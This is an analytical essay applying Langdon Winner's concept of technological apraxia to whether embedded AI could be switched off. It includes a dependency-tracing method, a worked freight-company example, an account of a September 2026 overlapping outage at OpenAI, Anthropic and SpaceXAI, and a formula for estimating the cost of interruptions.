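# Technological apraxia and whether deeply embedded systems can be switched off

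## What Winner meant by apraxia

Technological apraxia is the condition in which the failure of one important part stops a whole technical system or throws it into disorder. The American political theorist Langdon Winner named the condition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), borrowing a medical term for the inability to perform coordinated movements. His interest in it was political. If people expect that switching off a major system would make their society fall apart, they will not seriously consider doing it, and the system becomes permanent whether or not anybody still wants it.

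The same expectation can apply to artificial intelligence (AI) as firms build it into software, logistics and services. This matters because some arguments that AI is safe enough to use assume that people could stop it if it went wrong. Whether they could depends partly on what else would stop with it. Writing about technology in general half a century earlier, Winner described how a society comes to own machines that it dares not turn off.

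Winner was born in 1944, took his doctorate in political science at Berkeley and later held a chair at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, according to Monoskop's *Langdon Winner*, an entry in an arts and humanities wiki. His book deals with two centuries of novels, philosophy and social theory in which technology escapes human control. He wanted to find out how much of that theme remains without the rebellious robots.

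### From divided work to a system that stops

Winner opens the chapter that contains the term by changing political scientists' usual question, "who governs?", to "what governs?" He asks whether the working requirements of large technical systems determine what the people in charge can do, whoever they are. To answer, he defines a series of terms, ending with apraxia because its definition uses the others.

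Division comes early in the list. Engineers and managers get results by cutting a task into operations and giving each one to a part, human or mechanical, that does little else. The idea goes back to Adam Smith. Winner takes its modern form from the historian Siegfried Giedion, who described mechanization as dissecting work and then, when the product is as complicated as a car, reassembling it. Specialization increases efficiency, but a part made for one job can seldom do another part's job.

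Somebody then has to join the separate parts into a working whole, and each part usually ends up linked to several others in several ways. Winner calls this complex interconnection and contrasts it with nature, writing that "eternal vigilance is the price of artificial complexity." A forest regulates and repairs itself, but people must maintain a telephone network for as long as they want to use it.

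Parts joined in this way rely on one another, though not equally. Winner points out that a household depends on the electricity company, but the company would be barely affected by losing the household. He calls this one-way relation dependence, and objects to admirers of technology who spoke of interdependence, as if everyone in a modern society needed everyone else equally and a new kind of community were forming. "Not every plug and not every socket is essential to the network," he writes. The parts of a system can therefore be ranked by how much of the system relies on them.

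According to Winner, most modern systems have a center near the top of the ranking that makes the plans and directs the rest. He grants a few exceptions, such as the research organization RAND, where attempts at central coordination got in the way of the work. He considers these exceptions paltry compared with the success of central control in the Apollo program.

Winner then proposes his one new word, "apraxia", for the condition in which "a significant link in a technical system ceases to function" and, as a result, "the whole system stops or is thrown into chaos". He considers it a constant danger in large networks of artificial parts.

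Winner's definition depends on the word "significant", since any big system loses parts every hour, as bulbs burn out and drivers call in sick, without suffering apraxia. He never says what makes a link significant, but his ranking of parts suggests that a link is significant when its loss stops other parts that cannot quickly do without it. The definition covers both stoppage and chaos, and the medical term fits chaos better. A patient with apraxia has working muscles but has lost the ability to put movements together. Similarly, a delivery company whose dispatching software fails still has its trucks, fuel and drivers, but cannot get them to the right addresses.

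Some sixty pages later, Winner uses the word more broadly. He argues that large producers shape their customers' wants through advertising because wants that arose independently would be "an invitation to apraxia". A factory that has to run at a steady pace can be disrupted when buyers stay away, just as it can when a shipment of steel fails to arrive. Winner counts workers, customers and whole organizations as parts of a technical system, as well as equipment, and the absence of any of them may stop the rest. Early in the book he discusses an extreme fictional case, E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground and rely so completely on a single Machine that they can no longer conceive of another life.

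### Veblen's precedent and Winner's two examples

Worry about large breakdowns goes back at least to Marx, but Winner credits the American economist Thorstein Veblen with first stating it in terms close to Winner's own. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), in the chapter *The Captains of Finance and the Engineers*, Veblen described modern industry as a system of "interlocking mechanical processes", different in kind from older industry, which had relied on the skill of craftsmen. In lines that Winner quotes, Veblen argued that each part of such a system works properly only if all the others do, and that every further advance in specialization and standardization makes the whole less tolerant of a badly placed fault. He thought business as usual might soon be enough to cause "a fatal collapse".

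Veblen blamed business owners for "sabotage", by which he meant ordinary commercial practices such as holding back output to keep prices up. *Thorstein Veblen's critique of the American system of business* (2013), a commentary on his economics, explains that owners' interests can lead them to disrupt the coordination of production and set off a short-term crisis, while the public does best when the system runs smoothly.

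Winner keeps Veblen's mechanism but does not require a financier to set it off, since an accident can do the same. He also narrows the claim, which makes it much easier to defend. Veblen had written that the working of any part at all depends on the working of the rest, which, taken literally, implies that industry should halt every time a belt snaps. Industry has also specialized further for a century without the fatal collapse, which suggests that tolerance for disruption can grow as well as shrink. Managers can restore some of it with spare capacity, stocks and second suppliers when they think the expense worthwhile.

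Winner offers two events as evidence, both in a single sentence. His example of accidental breakdown is the 1965 blackout on the East Coast of the United States, and his example of breakdown by deliberate intervention is the energy crisis that followed the 1973 Middle East war. He calls the lessons sobering but does not say how far either disruption spread, how long it lasted or what people did in the meantime. The blackout fits his definition better than the energy crisis does. Electricity stopped in the blackout, and so did everything that depended on it and had no other supply. In 1973 oil became scarce and expensive but kept flowing. If that was apraxia, it was the chaotic sort, and much of economic life continued.

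Later in the book, Winner is openly suspicious of energy crises. He lists announcing a shortage among the ways large organizations justify their own growth, and gives natural gas, petroleum and electricity as then-current examples. He notes that power companies were spending millions to advertise luxury appliances while warning of the dangers of the energy crisis. He does not deny that real shortages occur, but he complains that the organization may hold a virtual monopoly on the facts, so that outsiders can see there is a shortage but are in no position to ask what alternatives exist.

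Taken together with the definition of apraxia, this implies that the people best placed to say a system cannot safely stop are often those with the most to lose from stopping it. Winner does not spell out this awkward implication. Their warning may well be right, but somebody still has to check it against evidence other than their word.

### How the fear of breakdown becomes a duty

Winner describes how the fact that a system would break down if a certain part failed turns into a command that everyone keep the system running. People who take the chance of calamitous breakdown seriously, he writes, come to feel a "moral imperative" to keep every major system running properly. Interference by anyone but an expert then looks malicious. Administrators regard apraxia with awe, and critics of the technological order sense that it is the last barrier to arranging things differently.

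Winner compares the place of apraxia in such thinking to that of the state of nature in the work of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people should obey a sovereign because life without one would be a war of all against all. The comparison is a good one because in both cases the alternative looks so terrible that nobody tries it, so nobody finds out how terrible it is. Winner had met a mild form of this attitude at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he then taught. Technically trained people kept telling him to learn technology before he criticized it, which he took more as a demand to conform than as a plea for understanding.

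The duty has a second source, which Winner calls the technological imperative in an earlier chapter. Technologies, he writes, are structures "whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". He insists that there is nothing occult about this. A device works only when its requirements are met. The instrumental requirements are other machines, skills and organizations. The economic ones, such as energy, materials and labor, can create scarcity where none existed. For example, there was no shortage of hearts before surgeons could transplant them.

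Anyone who wants to use a technology must therefore supply what it depends on, and whatever those things depend on in turn. A car needs factories, repair shops, fuel and highways before it is useful as ordinary transport. For a larger example, Winner quotes the economic historian David Landes on the industrial revolution. Textile machinery created a demand for steam engines and coal. The engines and machines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. The need to transport all of this in bulk led to the railroad and the steamship, which also needed iron and fuel. Nobody at the start of such a chain can foresee where it will end. Winner says that having a technology is very much like having a child, because one decision commits the parents to a long series of others.

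This reasoning is conditional. If you want a certain result and have chosen a way of getting it, you must provide what that way requires. The reasoning doesn't oblige anyone to keep wanting the result, or rule out another way of getting it. Winner argues that people forget the "if" once a technology serves what they regard as the necessities of life. The requirement then becomes a moral standard, used to tell the sane from the mad. A society that runs its homes on electricity must have enough power plants, and a person who objects to the next one seems to want the neighbors to go without power.

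Winner thinks no conspiracy of experts is needed to keep such systems running, because senators and voters can see as well as any engineer that the alternative is worse service, a lower standard of living or, at the extreme, social chaos. The same thing happens on a small scale. He quotes the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim, who ran an institution for psychotic children and tried to judge each new convenience before letting it in. The benefits were obvious at once, but the drawbacks often showed only after long use, when the staff relied on the device so heavily that no single drawback seemed a good enough reason to give it up.

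### Winner's answer to Seaborg

An obvious objection is that people built these things, so people can take them apart. Glenn Seaborg, a nuclear chemist and former chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, made this argument in *Man and Atom* (1972), written with Roger Corliss. He argued that technology is not a juggernaut, because human beings can tear it down, add to it or modify it "at will".

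Winner calls this "almost pure fantasy". He says real technologies do not permit such wholesale tampering. People add new technology under names like progress and growth, and they eventually discard some parts as obsolete, but they see the rest as more or less permanent and find the idea of tearing it down "unthinkable".

Winner treats "unthinkable" as a weaker word than "impossible". In the next paragraph he allows that Seaborg's idea may have some merit, and then proposes that people disconnect selected systems for a time to learn from the result. He later called this proposal "a more modest test of concept", as quoted by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. On the book's last page he still sees a prospect of liberation, provided it is "still thinkable to dismantle, to learn and start again".

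Winner's remark about obsolete parts also narrows his claim, though he seems not to notice. When an industry scraps an obsolete technology, it dismantles something people once relied on, and they carry on without it. So what he finds unthinkable must be removing a technology for some reason other than the arrival of a better one.

### The argument in numbered form

Nowhere does Winner set out his reasoning as a formal argument. Laid end to end, the remarks above come to something like this:

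1. A large technical system consists of specialized parts that rely on one another.
2. When a significant link in such a system fails, the whole system stops or falls into chaos.
3. People rely on the major systems for the necessities of life, so a stoppage does them severe harm.
4. Dismantling a major system would do the same harm as its failure.
5. That harm is greater than a society will accept.
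6. Therefore nobody can dismantle a major system.

The opening premise is hard to dispute, and the third seems safe for electricity, water and food. The argument is weak in three places.

One questionable step in the argument is from the failure of a single link to the failure of the whole system. Even if the parts rely on one another, losing any given part will not necessarily bring down the rest. The part has to be a significant link, and neither the size of the system nor the number of its connections shows that it is, as Winner's own remark about plugs and sockets illustrates. The argument also risks being circular, because if a part fails and the system carries on, a defender can always reply that the part was not significant. The claim has content only if somebody says beforehand which parts of a particular system are significant, what relies on them, and how long those things can manage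 without them.

The step from sudden failure to planned removal has even less support, because Winner gives no argument for it. The people who lost their supply in his two examples chose neither when it happened nor how fast. With advance notice, which the East Coast did not have in 1965, people can build up stocks, train staff, build a substitute and move the most urgent functions first. The chain of coal, iron and railroads that Landes describes developed link by link, and people can in principle dismantle such a chain in an order that leaves each remaining link with what it needs. Some systems may allow no such order, or the substitute may take longer to build than anyone is prepared to wait, but a blackout does not establish either of these, and each system has to be examined separately.

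A defender of Winner could reasonably reply that political decisions can rarely be made on a calm schedule, and that the need to switch something off often arises in an emergency. This reply is strongest for systems that people might one day need to stop quickly.

Finally, severe consequences do not make it impossible to switch a system off. Winner lists what follows if a society refuses to meet the demands of its technical systems, ranging from utterly bad service through a lower standard of living and social chaos to a more primitive form of civilized life. Societies have accepted some of the milder consequences when they had good reason, as with wartime rationing. Whether the consequences are too severe also depends on the harm of keeping the system running. If that harm is grave, even consequences that once seemed absurd to accept may be worth accepting. Seaborg and his critic are to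 some extent talking past each other. People are physically able to tear a technology down, as Seaborg held, but that ability matters little if nobody will bear the consequences. Neither point establishes how severe the consequences would be.

People may act on an argument even if it is weak in all these ways. If a system's administrators accept this one, they will not prepare a substitute for something they never expect to lose, and their staff will never practice working without it. When the system does stop, it will stop suddenly, and the results will be about as bad as everyone feared, partly because people believed the argument. This self-fulfilling effect is probably Winner's most durable insight, and none of the objections to the logic refute it.

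In the chapters on technological society, Winner reconstructs a theory that he finds scattered through the work of Oswald Spengler, Karl Jaspers, Lewis Mumford, Herbert Marcuse and above all the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and he extends it where he sees fit. He is reporting conclusions common to this literature when he says that human beings have fallen into a "pathological" dependence on their devices and that technical means tend to turn into ends. He keeps a certain distance from Ellul, whose arguments he considers impossible to falsify. He flatly rejects Ellul's view that every large system must come under the control of one central state, because he expects the big systems to have the power and the inclination to resist. If he is right, no single office could switch them all off.

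The name and definition of apraxia, the formulation of the technological imperative and the charge of fantasy against Seaborg are all Winner's own. So is the very strong claim near the end that people who rely for their existence on systems they neither understand nor control are not at liberty to change them at all. He describes the moral imperative as what follows for people who respect the danger, but he never says that he accepts it, and his own proposals go against it. He does not claim to have tested any of this. He sketches one possible test, which would look at how much public and consumer spending goes to meet the demands of technical systems, but says that such tests are not his present purpose. His case consists of careful distinctions and a handful of illustrations, and it includes no measurements.

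### The parts of an AI system

Applying these ideas to AI requires a few terms. A model is a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers instead of rules a programmer wrote. Its makers set those numbers through training, in which a computer runs through many examples, such as text, images or code, and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the results are good enough. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialized chips. The finished model is stored as a set of files, and anyone who has the files can copy them.

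Inference is running a finished model to do work. It happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question or a company's software sends a document to a model for sorting. Training and inference can stop separately. The models customers already use keep working if a company halts training, but halting inference immediately stops the work of every customer without an alternative.

A provider is a company that runs models and sells access to them, usually over the internet, so customers never hold the model files. Some developers publish their files, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without a provider. The computers that run models are mostly in data centers, which are buildings full of machines with their own power supply and cooling. A provider may own its data centers or rent space in someone else's, and one building may serve several providers as well as a lot of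 computing unrelated to AI. Switching off "AI" could therefore mean closing a building, ending one company's service, withdrawing one model or halting a training run, and each would stop different things.

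## Deciding what would be switched off and tracing what depends on it

"Switching off AI" can mean at least five different actions, which differ in who would lose out and what those people could use instead.

The mildest kind of shutdown is to withdraw one version of a model. Firms that have built products on that version have usually adjusted their instructions and checks to suit it. They have to repeat some of this work for the replacement, which may take an afternoon or several weeks. Some users will miss the old version for its own sake. The provider's other models keep running, so most people would notice nothing.

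Ending one provider's service removes all its models, along with the accounts, files and past conversations that customers keep there. Firms that built products on those models lose the products, and so do the people who use them, many of whom never knew which provider was involved. Customers can try to move to a rival, but their success depends on how much spare capacity the rival has and whether both providers rely on something that has also stopped.

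To remove AI from a single sector, such as freight or hospitals, a government would have to ban its use there, because nothing could be turned off for that sector alone. Providers would continue to serve everyone else. Changing providers would not help a hospital under the ban, which would have to manage with its staff and older software, so its patients could lose more than if a large provider closed. The wording of the ban also matters, because "AI" can include programs that hospitals and freight companies used long before chatbots existed.

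Halting the training of new frontier models (the most capable at the time) would cause losses mostly later on. Providers would lose their next products, and the makers of chips and data centers would lose orders. Users would lose expected improvements, including fixes to existing models if the halt also covered retraining. Because so little would stop immediately, some proposals would end training but leave inference running.

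The most drastic action is to stop all inference on large models. Every chatbot, coding assistant and other product built on such a model would stop on the same day, and customers could not switch to another provider. This would also be the hardest action to carry out, because no provider controls all the computers that run published models. Even if AI can't be switched off in this sense, the other four actions may still be possible.

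### The tracing procedure

Once somebody has chosen a target, they can work out what would stop with it. Business continuity planners, who prepare firms for fires and power cuts, have long done something similar. Adapted to AI, the procedure has four steps:

1. List the functions that use the system.
2. Follow the suppliers of each function, direct and indirect.
3. Estimate how long each function can be missing, and how long it would take to restore by other means.
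4. Mark every supplier that more than one function or fallback relies on.

A function is a piece of work that somebody needs done, so "telling customers where their parcel is" belongs on the list and "the chatbot" doesn't. A firm that lists the chatbot will look for another chatbot when it fails, and may overlook an ordinary tracking page that already does most of the work.

Direct suppliers are easy to find because they send invoices, but their own suppliers are harder to trace. On July 23, 2026, some users of ChatGPT and other OpenAI services got errors for almost seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic entering and leaving one region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but then the provider's automatic defenses against floods of hostile traffic caused a second wave of disruption.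 A shop might be affected by such a failure if its customer-service software sends questions to an OpenAI model. The shop pays the software vendor, the vendor pays OpenAI, and OpenAI pays the infrastructure provider, so the shop's own contracts would not mention that provider.

Customers often can't complete this step on their own. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argued in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* that when providers don't explain their failures, customers can't tell how concentrated their risks are or how likely a failure is to recur. He wants firms to map the infrastructure underneath the AI providers as well, which they can do only if the providers tell them what it is.

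The third step produces two lengths of time. The tolerable outage, T, is the longest time a function can be missing before the harm becomes unacceptable. The substitution time, S, is how long it takes to restore the function by other means after a particular supplier fails. The firm depends on that supplier for that function when S is greater than T, regardless of how often people use the system.

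T is partly a judgment, because somebody has to decide what harm is unacceptable, and a firm may tolerate a longer delay than a customer waiting for a refund would. S seems more like a fact, but it is easy to underestimate. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, points out that software written for one provider's API (the interface programs use to send requests to a service) won't switch to another provider automatically unless somebody has set this up beforehand. Even if the firm has already approved a second provider, it may still need to arrange logins and permissions, rebuild its instructions to the model, and transfer the background information the old model used.

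S also depends on which supplier has failed. If one provider goes down, a firm may be able to switch to a prepared alternative in minutes, but if both go down, it may have to find people to do the work. The fourth step therefore traces each fallback in the same way as the system it replaces. A shared link is any supplier that appears in two chains, and the most troublesome are those that appear in both a function's chain and the chain of its own fallback.

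### A worked example

Suppose a freight company buys three AI products from three vendors. One answers customers' questions by chat, another helps the company's programmers write code, and the third reads customs forms from scans and email attachments and enters the data in the company's records. The manager who signed the contracts believes no single failure could stop more than one product. The numbers that follow are invented.

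She starts tracing and finds that the chat and coding vendors both use models from Provider X, while the forms vendor uses Provider Y. The chat vendor has prepared an automatic switch from X to Y, but she learns that X and Y run these models on machines in the same data center, so shutting it down would disable both.

The next step is to estimate how long the work would take by hand. The company handles 900 customs forms a day, and a clerk needs ten minutes to enter one, so a day's forms take 150 hours. The company has eight clerks who know how to do this. At seven and a half hours each, they can supply 60 hours a day, enough for 360 forms. Only 300 of the day's forms are for perishable goods that cannot wait overnight, so the clerks can enter all of those and 60 others, while the backlog of ordinary forms grows by 540 a day. Preventing that backlog would take twelve more clerks, and the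 manager thinks it would take ten days to find and train them.

She splits the customs work into two functions and draws up this table:

| Function | Tolerable outage | Substitution time if X fails | Substitution time if Y fails | Substitution time if the data center fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 1 day | 10 minutes, by switching to Y | Not affected | 2 days, with temporary staff |
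| Writing code | 5 days | 1 day, with another tool | Not affected | 1 day, with another tool |
| Entering urgent forms | 1 day | Not affected | 2 hours, with clerks | 2 hours, with clerks |
| Entering ordinary forms | 3 days | Not affected | 1 day, by moving to X | 10 days, with new clerks |

If X or Y fails alone, every function comes back within its tolerable outage, so the company doesn't depend on either provider. It does depend on the data center to answer customers and handle ordinary forms. Nobody at the company had ever dealt with the data center or had reason to know its name.

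Programmers have the coding tool open all day, so it is probably the most heavily used of the three. But the company doesn't depend on it at all, because existing programs keep running while the programmers look for a replacement. The result for the urgent forms is good only because the manager separated them from the rest. If she had left customs work as a single line with a tolerable outage of one day, she would have concluded that the whole function was in danger and might have spent money protecting forms that could have waited.

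A prepared connection to a third provider in another building would end the dependence in both rows. Someone would also need to check that connection, since the third provider may rent space from the same landlord.

Because the two providers share a data center, the usual calculation also overstates how much a backup helps. Suppose each provider is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if the data center's own failures account for half of each provider's downtime, both will be down at once at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. The company is then without either provider for about fifty times as long, even though each provider is as reliable as before.

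### The outage of September 3, 2026

Something similar happened on a Thursday morning in September 2026, when OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok failed at overlapping times. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's company, which many reports still call xAI. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, reported during the outages that single outages are common but losing all three at once is unusual.

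Published accounts disagree about the times, partly because the companies posted updates as they went along and other sites copied them at different moments. In Pacific time, the records come to this:

| Company | First reported | Ended | Explanation the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 or 6:26 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | 6:30 | 10:05 or 10:07 | An outage at its Memphis computing center |
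| OpenAI | 7:43 or 7:58 | Fix applied at 8:17 or 8:50; resolved at 9:15 or 9:55 | A routing error |

The times in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* put Claude's trouble seven minutes before Grok's, although the article describes Grok as the earliest confirmed failure. The order may not mean much, since a status page records when an employee or a program posted a notice, and the fault may have started earlier.

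Anthropic's updates also show that an outage can affect only some of a provider's models. According to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a third-party copy of the updates, Anthropic had identified the cause by 6:41 and listed seven affected models at 6:50. By 8:25 all but two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, had recovered. Those two had problems for another 51 minutes. Customers using a model not on the list could presumably have worked through the morning. The disruption affected Claude's website, its API, the coding tool Claude Code and the office assistant Cowork.

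OpenAI's times are the hardest to reconcile. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), another copy of a company's status notices, shows OpenAI investigating at 7:43 and applying a remedy at 8:17. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lists the same two notices, identically worded, at 7:58 and 8:50, and puts the end of the incident at 9:55. The earlier times match OpenAI's account of a routing error, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), which adds that OpenAI's page later recorded another period of errors. So either the two sites recorded one incident at different times, or OpenAI had two incidents in quick succession and some reporters merged them. Either way, users seem to have noticed before OpenAI did, because IsDown's record of their complaints begins sixteen minutes before the first official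 notice.

This affects how long customers were without all three services. Ticong compared the companies' records and calculated 93 minutes, from 7:43, when OpenAI's trouble officially began, to 9:16, when Claude's ended. If ChatGPT was working again from 8:17, the three were down together for only 34 minutes. Some customers probably experienced the shorter outage and others the longer one.

IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* takes its figure from Downdetector, a site that collects user complaints, and adds that the outage was ChatGPT's largest by that count in more than a year. It affected fifteen parts of ChatGPT, including login, search and voice, and four parts of the coding tool Codex. IsDown and Pulsetic nevertheless list OpenAI's incident as minor, while Pulsetic lists Anthropic's as major. Neither the label nor the number of complaints helps much in filling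 in the table above. A complaint can come from someone whose business has stopped or someone who wanted help writing a poem. Some work may also remain after an outage ends. OpenAI warned that some people who control Codex from a phone might need to pair the device again.

#### The Memphis data center

SpaceXAI was the only company to say where its failure happened. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), it apologized to Grok's users for an outage at "our Memphis compute center" and to its "impacted compute partners", whom it did not name. Musk promised corrective action, but the company did not disclose what had gone wrong.

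Anthropic is a compute partner, meaning a company that rents computing capacity. ITPro reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data center that Musk's company built in Memphis for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month, citing Bloomberg. SpaceX had tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centers and train models on all of them together. Signals took too long to travel between the sites, and the newer chips had to wait for the older ones, so SpaceX made better use of Colossus 1 by renting it to a competitor.

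Circumstantial evidence suggests that the Memphis outage took down both Grok and Claude. The two failures began within minutes of each other, SpaceXAI has admitted that at least some of its tenants were affected, and Anthropic blamed infrastructure. The pattern of affected models also fits. Anthropic gets computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well, according to ITPro, so losing one site could plausibly stop some models while others kept running.

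The conclusion may well be right, but it has a gap. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian article that also draws on Bloomberg, reports that Grok now uses two newer data centers, Colossus 2 and 3, which are more than ten miles from Colossus 1. If Claude was in one building and Grok in another, a fault inside one building would not explain both failures. A fault in something the sites share, such as a power supply or network connection, could explain both, as could a fault in Colossus 1 if some of Grok's work still ran there. SpaceXAI did not specify which building it meant, and Anthropic has not blamed an outside supplier.

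Nobody has connected OpenAI's failure with Memphis. Some users suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT, and OpenAI's trouble did start about an hour after the others'. However, the users in IsDown's record were seeing "404" errors, which a website returns when it cannot find the requested page. These errors fit a routing error better than an overload, since overloaded servers usually return other codes. Both explanations would be partly true if engineers were changing the routing to cope with extra visitors, but there is no public evidence that they were.

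Reporters looked for a simpler explanation, a failure at one of the large cloud companies. ITPro found that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally. Users also complained about Google's chatbot Gemini that morning, but Google never confirmed a general outage, and CircleID found no such incident in Google Cloud's incident history. IBTimes Australia wrote the next day that no company had published a detailed account of the cause. That may no longer be true of OpenAI, which has since marked its incident page "Write-up published".

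CircleID observes that separate failures within the same few hours have much the same effect as one shared failure on a firm whose only plan is to switch between a few outside providers. Cursor, a coding tool built on models from several providers, had service problems that morning and attributed them to the trouble at Grok and Claude. Those two suppliers compete with each other, and one is also a tenant of the other.

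The cause matters when deciding how to switch a system off. SpaceXAI could end the Grok service by refusing requests, and Claude would be unaffected. If a regulator closed Memphis data centers to end Grok, Anthropic might lose capacity that it pays more than a billion dollars a month for, and Claude's customers would lose service because of a decision about a different product. On September 3, nobody outside the companies could have said how large that loss would be.

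### Software, logistics and services

The most widely quoted figures about AI in the economy are counts of use. They are large and rising, but they include neither of the two times the test requires.

The most striking figures come from software. Anthropic claims in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in April 2025 that well over 30% of Google's new code involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted. Google's share has presumably risen since. Both companies sell AI coding tools and did their own counting. They also counted different things, so the figures are not comparable.

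Even if both are accurate, they describe how code gets written, and code that a model has already written runs without the model. If every coding assistant stopped tonight, banks and airlines would still have working software tomorrow. The immediate loss would be new improvements, most of which can wait, but repairs are more urgent. When a payment system breaks, its owner may be able to tolerate only an hour of downtime, and if the engineers on duty can no longer find the fault without AI, the owner depends on it. An 80% share doesn't show whether they can, because the engineers might be only somewhat slower without Claude, or they might have lost the skill or never read the code.

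Products that send a request to a model every time somebody uses them stop working when inference stops, as some of Cursor's functions apparently did. A firm tracing its software therefore needs to separate the programs that AI helped to write from the programs that need AI to run. Published percentages of AI-written code do not measure how much software needs AI to run.

In logistics, much of what people call AI is older than language models. In 1959, George Dantzig and John Ramser published a mathematical method for routing gasoline trucks in *The Truck Dispatching Problem*. ORION, the route planner that the parcel company UPS introduced widely in the 2010s, belongs to the same tradition. Such programs search for the cheapest arrangement of stops, loads or shelves that obeys a set of rules. They don't need a language model, so they would keep working if every language model provider closed.

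Freight companies use language models mostly for work that involves text. By 2025 the American freight broker C.H. Robinson was using them to read emailed requests, reply with prices and enter orders. They are also suited to handling customs papers and customers' questions. If inference stopped, trucks would still have routes and warehouse staff could still find their stock, but messages and forms would pile up. That backlog could hold up freight, because a container without a customs declaration does not leave the port. The company in the worked example got through the first days only because it still had eight clerks who could type in a form.

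For the same reason, a ban on AI in logistics could have very different effects depending on its wording. A ban that covered only language models would slow paperwork. If it also covered optimization software, dispatchers would have to plan thousands of routes by hand, and few companies have probably kept enough people who know how. The broader ban would do far more damage by removing programs that hardly anybody was worried about.

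Figures on services usually cover the whole economy. In the US Census Bureau's recurring survey of businesses, the share of firms reporting that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. Each firm that uses AI counts once, whether its owner occasionally uses it to edit an email or its entire billing department depends on it.

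Large companies have gone further. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings from AI stayed at 37%.

The flat earnings figure is weaker evidence against dependence than it looks. Earnings show whether AI has improved on the old way of working, but a firm can lose the ability to go back to the old way even if its earnings stay flat. Suppose a company replaces fifty telephone agents with a chatbot that costs the same. Its profits don't change, but once the agents have found other jobs, its substitution time rises from zero to several months.

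Counts of individual users have the same limitation on a larger scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That includes people who use it only once a week, and someone who can go six days without a tool has a fairly long tolerable outage. Others rely on it hourly, but the total doesn't show how many. During one outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, information technology staff at the University of Iowa, which has thousands of potential users, posted a notice that they had not so far observed any direct effect on people on campus. They suggested trying again in a few moments or using other tools for critical tasks. The notice is slight evidence, because the outage was still under way and some people may have been stuck without reporting it. Still, it shows how a short interruption can do little harm even where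 use is common.

The figures show that many people and firms would notice if AI stopped, but not how many would be in serious trouble. Firms are most likely to be in trouble if they use a model for work that cannot wait and have let the old way of doing it disappear. A survey that measures only use cannot distinguish these firms from one that tried a chatbot last week.

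## Measuring what a sudden interruption costs

A firm can depend on a system and still lose very little when that system fails for an afternoon. The loss depends mostly on how long the failure lasts, but rarely grows in proportion to it.

An interruption only postpones some work. If the tool that drafts a company's reports is down all morning, the staff can write them after lunch, and by evening the company may have lost nothing. Other work is worthless unless somebody does it on time. A traveler who gets no answer about a hotel room books elsewhere, and the hotel can't sell that night later. In other cases, losses are close to zero until a reserve runs out, and may then be large. After a power cut, a full freezer stays cold for many hours, a phone mast switches to its battery, and a factory may have a generator with a day's fuel.

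### A formula for short interruptions

For work that people postpone or lose, a rough estimate multiplies five numbers:

Cost = people affected × hours × share of work affected × share not made up later × value of an hour's work

Suppose an AI service fails for 3 hours at a firm with 1,000 staff, where an hour's work is worth $80 to the firm. The failure stops 40% of the work they would have done in that time, and half of the missed work is never made up. The staff fall behind by 1,200 hours and catch up on 600, so the firm loses 600 hours of work. The cost is 1,000 × 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × $80, or $48,000.

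The firm knows how many people it employs and how long the failure lasted, but it usually has to guess the share of work affected and the share not made up later. If the first could be anything from 20% to 60%, and the second anything from 25% to 75%, the cost could be as low as $12,000 or as high as $108,000. The formula also treats work made up later as costing nothing, although staff may have worked late to do it. It leaves out losses that start when a reserve runs out, such as those from the freezer. These need their own line, with the hour at which they start.

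A stop of a month, or 160 working hours, would change more than the hours term in the estimate. Changing that term alone gives $2.56 million. But making up half the missing work, which takes each employee 36 minutes after a three-hour failure, would take 32 hours each after a month. That is nearly a full week of overtime, so most of the missing work would never get done.

The share of work affected could fall if staff find other tools or go back to older methods, or rise if delays spread to colleagues, customers and suppliers. The table shows an invented example of each.

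| Term | 3-hour stop | Month-long stop, staff adapt | Month-long stop, delays spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Working hours | 3 | 160 | 160 |
| Share of work affected | 40% | 15% | 60% |
| Share not made up later | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Value per hour | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Cost | $48,000 | $1.73 million | $10.37 million |

Keeping the value at $80 is also a simplification. In a short failure, people put off whatever matters least, so the hours they lose are probably worth less than average. In a long failure, they run out of unimportant things to put off, and some customers leave for good.

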